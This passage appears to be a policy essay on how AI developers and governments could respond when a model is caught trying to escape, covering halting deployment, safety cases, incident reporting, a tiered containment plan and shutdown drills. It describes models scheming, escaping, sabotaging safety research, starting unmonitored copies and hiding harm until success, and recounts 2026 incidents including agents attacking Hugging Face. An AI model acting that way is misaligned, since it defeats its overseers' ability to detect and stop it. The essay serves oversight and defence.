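By August, Shlegeris was less hopeful. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, he argued that a developer might carry on even after catching an escape attempt. He repeated this doubt in Redwood Research's follow-up post, but added that such a developer would plausibly put a much larger share of its resources into preventing harm from scheming. That would be an improvement, but the model would keep running while the company improved its defences.

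Shlegeris recommends a halt until independent experts approve a restart, even if the company believes it has found and fixed the cause. If the government has appointed a suitable group of experts, the company should use it. The company should also publish its decision, its reasons and the experts' names before putting the model back into use.

Recent company policy has moved away from commitments of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was about safeguards in general, so it would not necessarily have applied to every caught escape attempt. But its removal shows that a company can easily withdraw a voluntary promise before anyone has to rely on it.

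Even without that pledge, Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations in July, and OpenAI later paused some training twice. These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic version of Shlegeris's prediction. But they lasted only days or weeks, and customers could still use the companies' products. A developer that caught its best-selling model scheming would face a much more expensive decision while its competitors kept selling their own models.

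An agreement between companies could reduce that pressure. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September three state lawmakers, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called for an industry-wide pact in response to the Hugging Face attack. If every member had to stop after a catch, each would lose less of its market by stopping. But a company might then have more reason to keep a catch secret, since reporting it would trigger the halt.

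SB 53 gives some protection against secrecy by prohibiting developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers within the company. An engineer who saw managers ignore a clear escape attempt could report it to the attorney general if the danger was serious enough.

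### Deciding in advance with a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular use of a system is safe enough. OpenAI made a proposal about safety cases in September 2026. Shlegeris describes how a safety case could make stopping the default. The developer would set out how it planned to use the model and what safeguards it would apply, then argue, with evidence, that the total risk of catastrophe from that use was below some limit, such as 2%. The plan would include a promise to stop if the developer found strong evidence of scheming, and would define concretely what counted as such evidence.

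After catching a model in an escape attempt, the developer could apply to use it again, but the new safety case would have to assume that the model was a schemer. The company would not have to debate whether to stop using the model while staff still disagreed about what the evidence meant, because anyone who wanted to restart it would have to make their case first.

The arrangement works only if someone outside the company can refuse the application. Shlegeris recalls that in mid-2023 AI companies were "semi-seriously" discussing externally reviewed safety arguments. He now thinks they are less likely to produce reliable ones for dangerous models.

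A safety case can also rest on a false assumption, as OpenAI's argument for its September training run did. A good safety case would therefore include a way to stop the model even if one of the main assumptions failed.

### Whether foiled attempts persuade people to act

Some people in the field worry that good defences could make a strong public response less likely. Aviation became safer partly because fatal accidents forced governments to act on problems engineers already knew about. If a company quietly foils every attempt by its weaker models, the public may see no serious incident until a model is capable enough to defeat the defences. On this view, AI control prevents the smaller incidents that might have led to regulation but doesn't prevent the catastrophic ones.

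Defenders of AI control reply that most dangerous acts would never become public. If a model sabotages safety research or starts an unmonitored copy inside the company, only the company could find out. They also doubt that a convenient small disaster would happen, because it would require an AI strong enough to escape, too weak to get much further, and likely to do obvious damage along the way. A capable schemer would have good reason to avoid visible harm until it had a real chance of success.

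Part of the disagreement is about who learns that the AI was caught. A foiled attempt known only to the company's safety team is very different from one the company has to announce.

The events of 2026 support the critics' view of what prompts people to act. OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June and decided not to disclose the hijacked German wiki. Within seven weeks of OpenAI's admission, the attack on Hugging Face, which had an outside victim, had led to a state hearing, a request from OpenAI for stricter law and the lawmakers' call for a pact.

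If the problem is that foiled attempts stay private, developers could publish them instead of letting attempts succeed. A law that required reports of clearly deliberate attempts, whether or not anyone was hurt, would provide much of the evidence that a successful attempt would, at far lower risk. For several kinds of incident, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a report only after somebody has been hurt.

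### Plans for containing an escaped AI

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for after an AI starts operating outside human control. It distinguishes accidents, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from adversarial cases, in which an AI deliberately resists control.

For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people prepare in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. If a circuit breaker fails, it should disconnect the system by default. For adversarial cases, he recommends increasingly severe steps that each stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

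| Class | Typical measures against an adversarial AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to a single data centre |
| 1 | Cutting off networks and computing power, with international coordination |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power supplies, despite catastrophic damage |

Containment is only the first stage. Gruetzemacher warns that if people lift the restrictions before removing the threat, they will be in roughly the same position as before. OpenAI's repair in early July is a small example, because it left the model unchanged.

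The plan's main weakness is that it largely omits detection and verification, though several of its decisions depend on them. For example, the choice between a circuit breaker and escalating measures depends on whether the AI is acting deliberately and why, which investigators may not know for weeks. A developer could avoid this problem by first stopping the model automatically, as if for an accident, and keeping it stopped until someone rules out an adversarial cause.

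If an early escape attempt goes uncaught, stopping the AI at later stages could be difficult and disruptive. Gruetzemacher draws on a 2025 study by Vermeer for RAND, a US research institute, which examined three technical options for stopping a rogue AI worldwide: AI tools to counter it, an internet shutdown, and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which can disable electronics over a wide area. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer describes a complete global network shutdown as particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI, but accepts that the AI would probably keep spreading, as the simulated worms did through unfiltered paths.

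Gruetzemacher also argues that credible plans could deter an AI by making it less sure that an escape would succeed. This fits the argument about parallel routes, as long as the AI believes people would carry out the plans. He acknowledges that an AI expecting to be replaced soon might take the risk anyway.

### What an exercise can measure

OpenAI tested its research environments for ways out in the autumn of 2026, and the METR and Redwood researchers looked for gaps in its monitoring. Neither effort mainly tested how quickly staff would stop every copy of a model. OpenAI's known response times come from real incidents, when the company was already exposed.

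A tabletop exercise is a cheap way to start. People with the relevant jobs talk through an invented crisis while an organiser gives them new information. They may discover that nobody on the night shift has authority to stop a training run, or that two companies would investigate the same attack for days without comparing evidence.

Role-play is much less useful for measuring whether people would recognise a crisis, because the participants already know there is one. It is also weak evidence about their willingness to act. Participants lose nothing by ordering a pretend shutdown, so an exercise in which everyone promptly stops the model does little to answer Shlegeris's doubt. The organiser also decides what the AI does next, so the result partly reflects the organiser's beliefs about AI.

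A more realistic exercise would place a harmless but convincing alert among the ordinary ones, without telling the staff on duty. The organisers would measure how long staff took to recognise the alert, decide what to do and stop the model, and could compare that time with OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

The exercise should sometimes include outsiders. The RAISE Act requires each large developer to name three people whom officials can contact. An organiser could call them on a Saturday, the day of the week the agents got into Hugging Face, and see who answers. The organiser could also send a test warning to another developer and time how long that company takes to check its own systems.

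A developer could test its willingness to switch off a commercial model by withdrawing the model for an hour and recording the consequences. Customers would complain, and some contracts might entitle them to compensation. The developer would then know which contracts to change before it had a real reason to switch the model off.
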